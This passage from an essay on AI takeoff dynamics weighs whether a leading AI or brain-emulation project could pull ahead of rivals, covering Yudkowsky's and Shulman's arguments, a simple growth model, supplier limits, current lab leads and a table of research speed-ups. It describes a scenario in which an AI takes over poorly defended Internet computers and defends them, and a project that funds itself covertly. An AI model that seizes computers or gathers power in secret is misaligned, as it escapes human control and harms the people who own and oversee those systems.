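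He called one of them recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor can use its own output to compete. A better AI can start work on its successor straight away, whereas a better plough does not make its inventor better at inventing. The AI project can benefit from the improvement without selling or publishing it. Yudkowsky thought this was why human brains took over while Engelbart's team did not.

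The other was that only one party can control a particular computer, whereas many people can use a good design at once. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defended them against other AIs. He also expected projects with different values to share less than Engelbart shared with his fellow scientists, particularly if each project thought that being first would decide everything.

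A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* added that most farming and industrial inventions are easy to take apart and copy, whereas a company can sell the use of an AI while keeping its code on the server. The difference is real, but it protects the program better than the ideas behind it, because engineers change jobs and a rival that sees something working knows it is worth attempting.

Reliance on suppliers limits how much even a very secretive project could keep for itself. Every leading developer depends on the same few makers of advanced chips, memory and lithography machines, and no AI has yet shown that it can replace them. A project could keep all of its software gains to itself and still have to share the proceeds with these suppliers. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this limit only if the AI can seize hardware or build its own, so the argument for a concentrated transition depends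 on the argument for an abrupt one.

### Shulman on emulations

Hanson expected brain emulations to bring fast growth shared across the economy. A project would start selling copies as soon as they were cheaper than human workers, despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. Customers and regulators would then need months or years to adjust, giving competitors time to catch up.

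Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, replied that the leading project would do better to use the copies to improve emulations. Once an emulation costs less to run than a skilled worker earns, the cheapest expert for this work is a copy of one of the project's own engineers. That engineer already knows the design, and a fast copy could learn a related field sooner than the project could hire someone. A few thousand people of mixed ability would have built the first version, but with a large share of a country's server farms, millions of copies of the best of them could work on the next.

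His model is short:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years spent on improving emulations so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run, which rises with s. Shulman argues that with little hardware, software improvements add too little research power to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, but that ten times as much hardware could bring an immediate intelligence explosion.

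The equation by itself doesn't quite support this. Multiplying h by ten makes the same history run ten times faster, but whether growth accelerates or fades depends on how e responds to s. Hardware matters more once human researchers are included in the equation, because a few emulations hardly change the pace set by people, while millions would set the pace themselves. Running ten times faster than a rival may be enough to make the transition concentrated.

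The project would need a backer to get the hardware. Shulman thought a government that learned of the technology would probably take it over and supply the server farms itself. Otherwise, the project could have fast emulations create music, books and games to sell online without revealing who made them, or it could negotiate secretly with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

Emulations might also keep secrets better than employees do. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes pressures that favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Copies that loyal would presumably be hard to bribe or hire away, which would weaken Hanson's argument that information leaks.

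Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, but the central step in Shulman's argument also applies to trained AI. A developer can use its best system for its own research before anyone else has access to it, and the largest developers already do.

### How large the leads are now

The lead in AI has passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic several times since 2024, and one company can lead in mathematics while another leads in software engineering. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models anyone can download trailed the best models by only about three months on average. So far this looks much more like Hanson's leaky world than like one project pulling away.

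These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, not unreleased ones like those in METR's investigation of Anthropic. If a company keeps a model to itself for four months, a competitor that is level with its public models is four months behind. Anthropic's worry that METR's evidence could help competitors suggests that its staff believe they know something valuable that could leak.

A lead of a few months has mattered little while everyone moved at the same pace, but it would matter more if the leader's research suddenly sped up. If one developer built a system that made its research ten times faster, and its nearest rival needed four more months to build one, the leader would make 40 months of progress at the old pace in that time. Forty months is about the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026.

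If the rival then speeds up in the same way, it will still reach any given level four months after the leader did. But the leader is now further ahead in capability at any moment, so it could do more to stop the rival from following.

The gap also depends on how much the rival speeds up in the meantime, for example by using AI that the leader sells:

| Leader's research speed | Rival's speed until it catches up with the breakthrough | Time the rival needs | Leader's progress by then, at the old pace |
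|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 4 months | 40 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 1.3 months | 13 months |
| 10 times | 5 times | 0.8 months | 8 months |

The top row is close to the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, and a tenfold speed-up may not be possible without far more chips for experiments. The lower rows show why it matters whether the leader sells access to its best system. Offering it to everyone earns money for more hardware but gives up most of the lead, while keeping it private means finding that money elsewhere. A rival that stole the system's weights could close the gap in a day.
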